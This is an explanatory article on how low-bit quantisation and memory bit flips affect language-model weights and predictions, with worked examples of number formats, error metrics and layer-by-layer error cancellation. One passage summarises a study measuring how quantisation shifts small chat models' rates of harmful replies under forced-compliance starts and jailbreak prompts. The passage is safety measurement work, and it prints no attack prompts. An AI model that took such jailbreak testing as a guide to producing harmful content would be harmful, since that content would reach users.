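# Robustness of language models to weight corruption and low-bit quantisation

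## How weights become next-token predictions, and how weights get damaged

A large language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its weights, billions of numbers that multiply the signals passing through it, store what it has learned. Developers usually release a model with sixteen bits per weight, often in the BF16 number format. Researchers compare damaged copies with this full-precision version.

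Many people run only quantised models, which save memory by storing each weight at lower precision, for example as one of sixteen values (four bits). A model with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight, but 18 gigabytes at the four and a half bits that a common "four-bit" format actually uses. Quantisation changes almost every weight a little, whereas a fault in a memory chip changes one weight or a few neighbouring ones, and the change can be enormous.

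Different kinds of weight damage can have very different effects on accuracy. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights inside Qwen3-32B, an openly released model, to four bits with no further correction, and its average accuracy over six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) report that a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, loses a significant part of its accuracy when a single bit in a critical position is flipped. To understand this difference, we need to know how a weight contributes to a prediction and how much each kind of damage can change the weight's value.

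### From a token to a prediction

The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector, which becomes the hidden state h(0) for that position in the text. In Qwen3-32B a hidden state has about five thousand entries. It then passes through a stack of L blocks, 64 of them in Qwen3-32B. Block ℓ computes an update u(ℓ) from the hidden states at this position and at all earlier ones, and adds it:

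h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + u(ℓ)

Because blocks only add, an error from an early block stays in the sum unless a later block contributes something that cancels it.

After the last block the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (Norm), multiplies it by a matrix W, the output head, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

x = Norm(h(L))

z = W x

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary

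W has one row per token, and token k's raw score, or logit, z(k) is the dot product of row k with x. Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.00, 1.78 and 0.39. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The margin between the two highest logits, A's and B's, is 0.22.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, so damage matters only when it moves logits relative to one another. Chen and colleagues give the exact condition. If Δz stands for the change in a logit, the top token a keeps its place as long as, for every rival j,

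z(a) − z(j) > Δz(j) − Δz(a)

If damage lowers A's logit by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.15, the difference between them shifts by 0.30. This is more than the margin of 0.22, so B becomes the most likely token. If the original probabilities of A and B had been 0.95 and 0.04, the margin would have been about 3.2, and A would have remained the most likely token after the same damage.

The program generates text by picking a token, appending it to the input and running the model again. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) splits this process into a prefill stage, which processes the whole prompt and caches intermediate results, and a decode loop, which produces one further token per pass. A wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. This makes free-running text awkward to analyse, because once two models have written different openings, they are predicting from different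 inputs.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the original and the quantised model the same text at every position, whatever either of them would have written. On identical input, the difference between the two hidden states after block ℓ is the hidden error, Δh(ℓ). It starts at zero if the embeddings are intact, and it grows or shrinks by the same kind of addition as the hidden state:

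Δh(ℓ) = Δh(ℓ−1) + Δu(ℓ)

This method leaves out how errors build up over a long answer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Three matrices that share a name

The phrase "output projection" causes real confusion in this literature, because people use it for matrices in quite different places.

Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part gathers information from earlier positions, and a matrix usually labelled o_proj writes the result back into the hidden state. The feed-forward part expands the signal into a wider vector, transforms it, and writes it back through a matrix labelled down_proj. These two matrices are the block output projections, and together they produce the update u(ℓ). Every block has its own pair (in mixture-of-experts models, one down_proj per expert). The output head W is applied once, after the last block, and produces a score for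 each token.

A damaged weight in an early o_proj matrix changes one entry of the hidden state, which every later block then uses, whereas damage to a weight in the output head changes one token's logit and affects only the softmax after it. Chen and colleagues round the matrices inside the blocks but leave the output head in BF16, so their results cover damage to o_proj and down_proj but not to the head. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) use "output projection" to mean o_proj.

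### Rounding, and the scale that weights share

Four bits can represent sixteen values. In INT4, the simplest scheme, these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, and each small group of weights shares one scale that converts these numbers back into weights. Round-to-nearest quantisation divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest allowed number. More elaborate methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to decide how to round.

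If a group contains the weights 0.07, 0.012, −0.034 and 0.004, and the largest is mapped to the integer 7, the scale is 0.01 and the weights round to 0.07, 0.01, −0.03 and 0. Adding a weight of 0.7 to the group raises the scale to 0.1, and the same four weights then round to 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.

The error is at most half a step in both cases, but the step has grown from 0.01 to 0.1. Formats use small groups so that a large weight reduces the resolution of fewer other weights.

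NVFP4, the format used in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, replaces the evenly spaced integers with the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, which are closer together near zero. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, each group of 16 weights has its own eight-bit scale, and the whole matrix has one more scale in 32 bits. The group's scale adds half a bit per weight, which accounts for the four and a half bits. The older MXFP4 format uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, so the scale often fits the group's weights poorly.

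Running the four example weights through both schemes shows what the uneven spacing buys. (The NVFP4 columns ignore the small extra error from storing the scale in eight bits.)

| Original weight | INT4 | INT4, beside 0.7 | NVFP4 | NVFP4, beside 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 |
| −0.034 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.035 | −0.058 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |

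NVFP4 does somewhat better here, though two of the four still round to zero because of the large neighbour. Across whole matrices, Chen and colleagues measured a typical NVFP4 rounding error of about 9.5% of the original weights' size.

GGUF is a file format, though lists of quantisation methods often include it. GGML's *GGUF* specification describes it as a way of storing models for fast loading, and a GGUF file can hold weights in many encodings. One of them, Q4_0, is close to the INT4 example above. *Tensor Encoding Schemes*, a reference page for the program llama.cpp, describes Q4_0 as round-to-nearest in blocks of 32 weights, where each weight is an integer times the block's scale. Reporting a test of "the GGUF version" of a model therefore doesn't specify how much damage the model carries.

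### Noise, zeros and flipped bits

Random noise is mainly a research tool. A researcher adds a random number to each weight, usually drawn from a normal distribution, and increases the spread of that distribution until the model's predictions break down. Noise is a useful comparison for rounding error because it can have the same average size without the same pattern.

Zeroing sets a weight to 0. Engineers do this deliberately to make models smaller (pruning), and rounding does it as a side effect, as the table shows. The error is the size of the removed weight, so removing a small weight usually does little damage. The exceptions are super weights, where removing just one ruins a model's output.

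A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Unlike in other kinds of weight damage, the size of the error has almost nothing to do with the size of the cause. *V-ABFT* (2026) traces such faults to cosmic rays and alpha particles that release charge in a circuit, and adds that smaller transistors need less charge to flip. Attackers can also cause flips on purpose. Huang and colleagues distinguish memory faults, which corrupt a stored weight before the chip uses it, from computation faults, which corrupt an intermediate result just after the chip produces it. A corrupted weight can cause errors on every pass until someone reloads the model.

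Memory errors are common in AI chips. Ko and colleagues cite a Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators with a mean of 35 errors per memory device per month, compared with 0.07 for ordinary server memory at ByteDance. The platforms and workloads differ, so the ratio of 500 is only a rough guide. Newer memory corrects many errors internally, but some still get through. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 72 interruptions from memory errors that the hardware could not correct, or one every 18 hours.

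How bad a flip is depends on which bit it hits. A BF16 number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and seven mantissa bits m that hold the digits after the leading 1. Its value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

Flipping a mantissa bit changes the value by at most half. Flipping the sign bit reverses it. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies or divides the value by 2^(2^p), and for the top bit (p = 7) that factor is 2^128, about 3 × 10^38. Applied to a weight of 0.02, the rule gives the following:

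| Bit that flips | 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|
| last mantissa bit | 0.0201 (a change of 0.6%) |
| first mantissa bit | 0.028 |
| sign bit | −0.02 |
| lowest exponent bit | 0.01 |
| third-lowest exponent bit | 0.32 |
| second-highest exponent bit | about 10^−21, in effect zero |
| highest exponent bit | about 7 × 10^36 |

Only one of the sixteen bits is ruinous here, which is typical. Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude stores a 0 in its highest exponent bit, so flipping that bit can only make the weight enormously larger. Any weight between about 0.00003 and 2 in magnitude stores a 1 in each of the next three exponent bits, so flipping one of those can only shrink it. A random flip in a BF16 model is therefore usually harmless, but has a one-in-sixteen chance of producing a number large enough to swamp the values it is combined with. FP16, the other common sixteen-bit format, has five exponent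 bits, and its worst flip multiplies a weight by 65,536, which is still very bad but about thirty-three orders of magnitude milder than the worst flip in BF16.

Integers have no exponent, so the worst flip in a four-bit integer moves it by only eight steps. A flip from 7 to −1, for instance, changes the weight from 0.07 to −0.01 at a scale of 0.01. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) therefore ranks plain integers as far more resilient than floating-point numbers, and places quantised weights between the two because they share a scale. The scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in it changes every weight that uses it. By the same exponent rule, the worst flip in an NVFP4 group scale, which has four exponent bits, multiplies 16 weights by 256. The worst flip in the 32-bit scale multiplies an entire matrix by 2^128. Quantising a model therefore removes most of the bits where a single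 flip can cause an extreme error, but a flip in one of the few that remain can do more harm than before because it affects many weights at once.

### Measuring the harm

Return to the three-token vocabulary, in which the original model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and suppose that the text really continues with A. Here are two invented damaged copies of the model:

| Model | A | B | C | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | KL divergence | Top token |
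|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0 | A |
| Copy 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 0.02 | B |
| Copy 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.32 | A |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Both measure how well a model predicts real text, and neither depends on what the original model predicted. Copy 2 scores better than the original on both.

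KL divergence compares the damaged model with the original directly. For original probabilities p and damaged probabilities q it is

KL = Σ p(k) × ln(p(k) / q(k))

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree everywhere, and it gives most weight to tokens to which the original model assigned high probability. It is about fourteen times as large for copy 2 as for copy 1. Yet only copy 1 produces a flip, meaning that its top token differs from the original's. (This is unrelated to a bit flip in memory.) Flips depend more on a small margin than on a large disturbance, so they can occur even when KL divergence is low. A flip is also not necessarily a mistake. If the text had continued with B, copy 1 would have been the better predictor.

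Accuracy is the share of benchmark questions that a model gets right. On multiple-choice tests, the evaluation program usually compares the scores that the model assigns to the candidate answers and picks the highest, without having the model generate any text. Many answers can change while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Rababah and colleagues, a model scores 75% before and after quantisation, but 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right.

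| | Quantised model right | Quantised model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 60% | 15% |
| Original model wrong | 15% | 10% |

Nearly a third of the results have changed, but accuracy is still 75%. At that accuracy, the top-left cell could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, so up to half of all results could change without affecting accuracy. The table also doesn't show where the two models choose different wrong answers.

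Rababah and colleagues call the top-left cell "correctness agreement" and propose it as a separate measure. It is useful, but they also subtract it from 100% and treat the remainder as a flip rate, which overstates the change. In the example, this would give 40%, because it counts the 10% of questions that both models fail.

### Chat templates

A model trained only on raw text continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the president's name and then continues with a jumble of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further for conversation, answers in two sentences and stops.

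Conversational models learn this behaviour in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark who is speaking and where a turn ends. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the template places one marker before the question to open the user's turn, one after it to close the turn, and then another to open the assistant's turn. The model then predicts a token, ideally the first word of an answer.

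The chat template's markers pass through the same damaged weights as any other token. They also change the start of the input, where one token often receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning (an attention sink). The same damaged model can therefore have different hidden states and margins depending on whether the tester applied the template. Chen and colleagues ran all six of their benchmarks without a template, so they measured the 0.43-point loss outside the format in which most people would use Qwen3-32B.

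## What four-bit rounding does to a model's predictions

Rounding Qwen3-32B to four bits changes its most likely next token about one time in ten, but hardly affects its benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues compared the BF16 original with the NVFP4 copy on 64 passages of 512 tokens from each of three collections: web pages (C4), Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) and school maths problems with worked solutions (GSM8K).

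| | C4 | WikiText-103 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| KL divergence | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.079 |
| Positions where the top token flips | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Share of the original's top ten tokens that stay in the top ten | 88.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

The rise in cross-entropy corresponds to a perplexity 2 to 4% higher than the original's.

The 0.43-point fall in average accuracy comes almost entirely from one of the six benchmarks, WinoGrande, where the score dropped from 72.85% to 70.48%. The other five scores each changed by less than half a point, two of them upwards, and their average fell by 0.04 points. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for each WinoGrande score, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

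### Why so many flips do so little harm

A flip needs only a small disturbance if the top two tokens are close. If p(a) and p(b) are the original probabilities of the top token and its nearest rival, the smallest KL divergence at which b can draw level with a is

p(a) × ln(2p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))) + p(b) × ln(2p(b) / (p(a) + p(b)))

For probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 this comes to 0.006, far below the averages in the table, and for 0.95 and 0.04 it is 0.52, several times higher than those averages. KL divergence varies from position to position, but averages of 0.045 to 0.090 are about what we'd expect if rounding overturns many close predictions and few confident ones.

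This also helps explain why GSM8K has fewer flips than C4 despite a higher KL divergence. Chen and colleagues also report the rise in cross-entropy as a percentage, which implies the original model's cross-entropy is about 2.7 on C4 and 1.2 on GSM8K. The model's next-token predictions are much more confident in a worked maths solution, so its margins there are probably wider.

On all three collections, cross-entropy rises by about half the KL divergence or less. The two numbers would be equal on average if the original model had generated the test text by sampling from its own probabilities. The rise is smaller on real text because the original model's probabilities are imperfect, so moving away from them sometimes improves the prediction.

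Benchmark accuracy misses even more changes in a model's predictions, because a program that only compares candidate answers does not detect a switch between, say, "big" and "large" in the middle of a sentence.

Quantisation harms predictions on some inputs more than others. Chen and colleagues cite *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which links the larger errors to the size of the hidden states, the signals in late layers and the gates inside the feed-forward parts. A quantised model can therefore lose little on average and still do badly on a few inputs.

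### Fewer bits and smaller models

The KL divergence between a model and its quantised copy depends on the number of bits and the size of the model. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights with their quantised copies. The divergence was smallest at eight bits and still small at four bits for all three sizes. At three bits it was noticeably larger, but it decreased with model size. At two bits it was large, and performance was consistently poor.

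They show only the best-performing quantisation method at each bit width, so their four-bit results describe good quantisation and not necessarily plain round-to-nearest.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gives figures for round-to-nearest and MXFP4 copies of three small chat models. The test text consisted of replies that each BF16 model had written to 200 harmless prompts. The last three columns show how much the cross-entropy of those replies rose:

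| Format | Bits per weight | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | 0.026 | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | 0.038 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.069 | 0.265 | 0.221 |

Eight-bit rounding does almost no damage here. At four bits, smaller groups help all three models, as we'd expect, because a large weight makes the rounding steps coarser for the other weights in its group. But Llama-3.2-3B degrades only about a quarter as much as the two Qwen models in every four-bit format, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model tolerates rounding.

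People with a fixed amount of memory must often choose between a small model at high precision and a large one at low precision. Qwen3-8B at sixteen bits per weight and Qwen3-32B at four both take up about 15.3 gigabytes. Ayadi and colleagues found that, for the same total number of bits, going from sixteen bits per weight to four improved both accuracy and perplexity, because the extra weights helped more than the lower precision hurt. Below four bits the advantage reversed. The larger model was also faster in their test on one A100 chip, where the four-bit Qwen3-32B produced 150 tokens per second and the sixteen-bit Qwen3-8B produced 110.

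Ayadi and colleagues also argue that moderately sized four-bit models are the most reliable, meaning that their uncertainty best separates wrong answers from right ones. I think this is a weaker result.

On unmodified trivia questions, the full-precision Llama-3-70B scored 0.503 on this measure, where 0.5 is chance, while the 8-billion-weight model scored 0.715. The decline among large models therefore appears even without quantisation.

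### Changed answers behind a stable score

Quantisation can flip whole answers as well as single tokens. Kaya cites *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that quantised models flip individual answers while accuracy stays flat.

Rababah and colleagues looked for the same effect in four models, using llama.cpp formats from eight bits down to two. The table below shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B. The "changed" columns show the share of answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which equals the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the correctness agreement.

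| Version | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | ARC accuracy | ARC changed | HellaSwag accuracy | HellaSwag changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 8.16 | 74.1% | – | 41.5% | – |
| 8 bits (Q8_0) | 10.23 | 62.8% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 8.5% |
| 4 bits (Q4_K) | 10.50 | 62.0% | 21.5% | 43.4% | 8.9% |
| 3 bits (Q3_K) | 11.44 | 60.4% | 24.1% | 42.5% | 8.2% |
| 2 bits (Q2_K) | 16.95 | 54.2% | 27.9% | 38.8% | 8.9% |

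The HellaSwag columns are doubtful evidence that rounding changes individual answers while accuracy stays stable. At four bits, nearly 9% of the results changed while the score rose by two points. About the same share changed at eight bits and at two, which is hard to explain if rounding caused the changes.

The ARC and perplexity columns have a similar problem. ARC accuracy falls by 11.3 points and perplexity rises by a quarter between full precision and eight bits, but Kaya found no measurable loss at eight bits in the chat version of the same model. Another model, Vicuna-7B, gains ten points on ARC at eight bits. Rababah and colleagues may well have scored the original models with a different set-up from the quantised ones, in which case rounding did not cause many of the changed answers.

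Comparing the quantised versions with one another avoids this problem. Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.8 points lower on ARC at four bits than at eight, and its perplexity is under 3% higher. At two bits, it scores 8.6 points lower than at eight, and its perplexity is two thirds higher.

Rababah and colleagues report a flip rate of 31.8% for Mistral-7B on ARC at six bits, which includes the questions that both versions got wrong. Without those, the rate is 15.4%. Chen and colleagues' token counts are therefore stronger evidence for flips at four bits, since they come from a direct comparison on identical text.

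### From one token to a different reply

In a chat, each model continues its own text. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the original and quantised models write the same reply until they first differ on which token is most likely, and then their replies diverge.

Suppose the original and quantised models have both written "A good first pet is a", and the original gives "cat" a probability of 0.41 and "dog" 0.40. A tiny error makes the quantised model choose "dog", and the rest of its reply is about dogs. Even if its original weights were restored at that moment, it would go on writing about dogs, because the word is now part of its input.

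Small flip rates add up quickly over a reply. If the top token flipped independently at 2% of positions, the chance of matching the original on all 128 tokens would be 0.98^128, or about 8%. At 10%, it would be roughly one in 700,000. Real flips aren't independent, and a model usually assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in its own greedy text than to those in a web page, but exact matches should still be rare.

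Kaya's eight-bit comparison supports this. The test program gave the three chat models 562 harmful requests, forced the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and let each model continue for up to 128 tokens. A larger model judged whether the reply delivered the harmful content. Rerunning the unmodified BF16 weights on 100 of these prompts gave identical text for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, so random variation in the software doesn't explain the differences below.

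| 8-bit copy compared with BF16 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies identical token for token | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| Prompts whose judged label changed | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Change in the rate of harmful replies (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The wording of most replies changed, but far fewer replies changed label, and the label changes largely cancelled out. None of the three changes in the overall rate is distinguishable from zero. Kaya attributes the label changes to replies that were already close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where one early token can change the outcome in either direction. A few striking before-and-after examples are therefore poor evidence that quantisation has made a model more or less safe.

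At four bits, about twice as many labels changed, and in two cases the overall rate also changed. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in the same forced-start test. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change on that test, but its compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8% when it could write the start of the reply itself. Its eight-bit copy showed no significant change on those prompts.

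The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which version had produced them, and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Both the hand labels and the judge model's labels show a rise, but the judge model missed many replies that had begun to comply when they hit the length limit.

### Longer chains of thought

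Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, sometimes more than 20,000 tokens long. A quantised model can't match the original's chain exactly at that length, but many different chains can lead to the same answer. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured how often the answer stays the same after quantisation and how much longer the model takes to reach it. They used greedy decoding and integer formats with groups of 128 weights.

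The table gives average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks and the average change in chain-of-thought length for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights. HQQ is a quantisation method that needs no sample text.

| Version | 4B accuracy | 4B length | 30B accuracy | 30B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 72.5% | – | 74.8% | – |
| INT4, round-to-nearest | 61.2% | +42.5% | 75.6% | +43.0% |
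| INT4, GPTQ | 71.6% | +12.0% | 74.6% | +3.7% |
| INT4, AWQ | 73.2% | +8.2% | 74.1% | +14.4% |
| INT3, GPTQ | 67.1% | +48.7% | 74.7% | +19.0% |
| INT3, AWQ | 45.7% | +276.1% | 68.4% | +32.8% |
| INT3, HQQ | 55.4% | +292.1% | 64.4% | +60.1% |

With round-to-nearest at four bits, the larger model keeps its accuracy but needs 43% more tokens. The smaller model also needs more tokens, and it loses 11.3 points of accuracy. However, its average on three easier benchmarks rises slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%, so testing on those alone would miss the problem.

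GPTQ and AWQ avoid most of the damage at four bits. But at three bits, the smaller model loses 5.4 points with GPTQ and 26.8 with AWQ.

Lian and colleagues measured these accuracies on only 100 questions per benchmark, and 30 for the competition maths test AIME25, where each question is worth 3.3 points. Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, but the smaller model's fall on AIME25 under four-bit round-to-nearest, from 76.7% to 50.0%, is a difference of eight questions.

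The largest length increases also depend heavily on two coding benchmarks. For the smaller model with three-bit AWQ, the average chain on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609 while accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. Excluding the two coding benchmarks reduces the average increase for that version from 276% to 85%.

Lian and colleagues found that the longer chains contained more intermediate steps and more passages that repeated or rechecked earlier reasoning without making the answer more accurate. According to Chen and colleagues, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) also reports longer chains under aggressive quantisation, and cases where the model failed after reaching a correct intermediate answer.

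The extra tokens that a quantised model generates can cancel its speed advantage. In Lian and colleagues' tests, four-bit weights let the chip produce 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second, but the smaller Qwen3 model took 292 seconds to complete a set of multi-step reasoning problems (BBH) at four bits and 285 seconds at BF16.

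## Why rounding errors stay small on their way through the layers

Four-bit rounding gives each of the 448 large weight matrices in Qwen3-32B's blocks an error of about 9.5%, but these errors don't build up enough over the 64 blocks to swamp the signal. The usual explanation is that the rounded weights stay close to the originals. The cosine between a matrix and its rounded copy, which is 1 when both point in exactly the same direction, is about 0.9955.

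Chen and colleagues tested this explanation on an untrained model by giving Qwen3-32B random starting weights, rounding them to NVFP4, and running the unrounded and rounded versions on the same text. The random weights rounded as accurately as trained ones, with the same cosine and 9.5% error. But the error vector in the final hidden state was 5.5 times as long in the random model as in the pretrained one (the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

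Hidden states also differ in length from model to model, so it is fairer to divide the length of the hidden error by the length of the original hidden state. This gives the relative hidden error, and every model that Chen and colleagues compared in this way had far more of it before training than after:

| Model | Final relative hidden error, random weights compared with pretrained |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9 times |
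| Qwen3-32B | 6.7 times |
| OLMo3-32B | 5.9 times |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.0 times |
| OLMo3-7B | 3.7 times |

Something that a model acquires in training must therefore keep the error small.

### How two errors add

Block ℓ receives an inherited error Δh(ℓ−1) and adds a new error Δu(ℓ). Their sum is the error that the next block inherits, and its squared length is

‖Δh(ℓ)‖² = ‖Δh(ℓ−1)‖² + ‖Δu(ℓ)‖² + 2 Δh(ℓ−1)·Δu(ℓ)

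The dot product at the end equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and the new one has length 4:

| Cosine between the errors | Squared length of the sum | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 + 16 + 12 = 37 | 6.1 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 9 + 16 = 25 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 9 + 16 − 12 = 13 | 3.6 |
| −0.75 | 9 + 16 − 18 = 7 | 2.6 |

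At a cosine of −0.5, the total error still grows from 3 to 3.6, but much less than it would if the errors were perpendicular. It shrinks only if the cosine is below −2/3.

Unrelated directions in a space with five thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.014. This holds in the random Qwen3-32B, where the dot-product term is at most 0.16% of the squared new error at every block, so the squared errors add up.

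In the pretrained model, the new error from each block tends to point against the error inherited from earlier blocks, which Chen and colleagues call counteraction. Over the first 48 blocks, the dot-product terms between the two errors cancel 50.2% of the total squared new error.

This can happen even when the angle between the two errors is only slightly more than 90 degrees. If the inherited error is four times as long as the new one, a cosine of about −0.06 cancels half of the new error's squared length.

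### Error compared with the signal

A hidden error matters less if the hidden state around it is larger. Writing R(ℓ) for the relative hidden error after block ℓ, and u for the block's original update u(ℓ), Chen and colleagues split the change in its square exactly into three terms:

R(ℓ)² − R(ℓ−1)² = added + interaction + alignment

added = (‖u‖² / ‖h(ℓ)‖²) × (‖Δu(ℓ)‖² / ‖u‖² − R(ℓ−1)²)

interaction = 2 Δh(ℓ−1)·Δu(ℓ) / ‖h(ℓ)‖²

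alignment = −2 R(ℓ−1)² × h(ℓ−1)·u / ‖h(ℓ)‖²

The added term is positive when the block's update is relatively more corrupted than its input. The interaction term is the same dot product as before, scaled by the size of the hidden state. When the update points the same way as the hidden state, the alignment term is negative because the signal grows and the existing error becomes a smaller share of it.

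Over all 64 blocks of the pretrained Qwen3-32B, the interaction term cancels 63.4% of the added term and the alignment term cancels another 18.4%, leaving 18.2%. In the random model, the two terms together amount to 0.09% of the added term.

The 6.7-fold gap in relative error is a 45-fold gap in squared relative error. Cancellation leaves 18.2% of the added term instead of nearly all of it, which accounts for a factor of roughly 5.5. The remaining factor of about 8 must come from the added term being much smaller in the pretrained model.

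### What happens without the cancellation

The cancellation may partly explain why the added term is smaller, since a block that receives a less corrupted input also produces a less corrupted update. To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the direction of the new errors in blocks 17 to 48 of Qwen3-32B, where the cancellation is strongest, and recalculated everything downstream.

In one version, they made each new error perpendicular to the inherited error, as in a random model, by removing the part that lay along the inherited error and stretching the remainder to the new error's original length. In the other version, they reversed any new error that would have cancelled part of the inherited error, so that it added to the inherited error instead.

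Removing the cancellation multiplied the final relative hidden error by 2.94, and reversing it multiplied the error by 8.41. Both changes also raised KL divergence sharply. In Qwen3-8B, removing the cancellation from blocks 6 to 23 multiplied the squared relative error by 4.8, or the relative error by about 2.2.

I put more weight on the removal than on the reversal. Reversal forces errors to reinforce one another, which doesn't happen even in a random model, so a large effect is expected. Removal changes each new error only enough to make it perpendicular, yet it nearly triples the final error. It also increases the added term in the affected blocks of Qwen3-32B by a factor of 4.3, which supports the idea that cancellation both offsets existing errors and keeps later ones small.

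Even so, 2.94 is well below 6.7. The removal covered only half the blocks, and the random model differs from the pretrained one in many other ways, so cancellation is a major part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

The cancellation doesn't depend much on how the error enters the model. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across the blocks when they rounded the signals passing between matrices instead of the weights. In Qwen3-4B, the patterns under GPTQ and AWQ were almost identical to the one under round-to-nearest, with correlations above 0.998. But more cancellation didn't necessarily mean a better quantised model, because the final damage also depends on how much new error each block adds and how the output head transforms the remaining error.

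### Why a block opposes an error it inherits

A block's update can be wrong because its own weights are rounded or because its input is already corrupted. Let F be the block's calculation with the original weights, F̂ the same calculation with rounded weights, and ĥ the corrupted input. The new error splits into

Δu = [F̂(h) − F(h)] + [F̂(ĥ) − F̂(h)]

The first bracket changes only the weights, and the second changes only the input. On average, the weight part is 84% as large as the input part, but the response to the corrupted input accounts for 99.9% of the cancellation. Splitting the error in the other order, with the original weights in the second bracket, gives the same conclusion.

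The cosine between the error from a block's own rounded weights and the error inherited from earlier blocks stays within 0.02 of zero at every block. This is expected, because the rounding errors in a block's weights are unrelated to the errors earlier blocks made. The block's response to its input can oppose the inherited error, because that error is part of the input.

For example, imagine a hidden state with only one number, x, and a block that adds 5 − 0.2x to it:

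| | Original | Quantised | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Update | +3 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
| Output | 13 | 15.4 | +2.4 |

The block adds less when its input is larger, so part of any excess disappears. This works without access to the original model's value of 10.

In this example, the update and the hidden state are positive in both models, but the two errors have opposite signs. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in Qwen3-32B, where the original update points broadly the same way as the hidden state in 65.6% of blocks, while the new error points against the inherited error in 82.5%. Blocks therefore don't cancel errors simply by opposing their whole input.

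### Correction in undamaged models

Similar behaviour occurs in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that different blocks make on ordinary text. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each block's update tended to reverse part of the one just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Updates from blocks further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed the same way.

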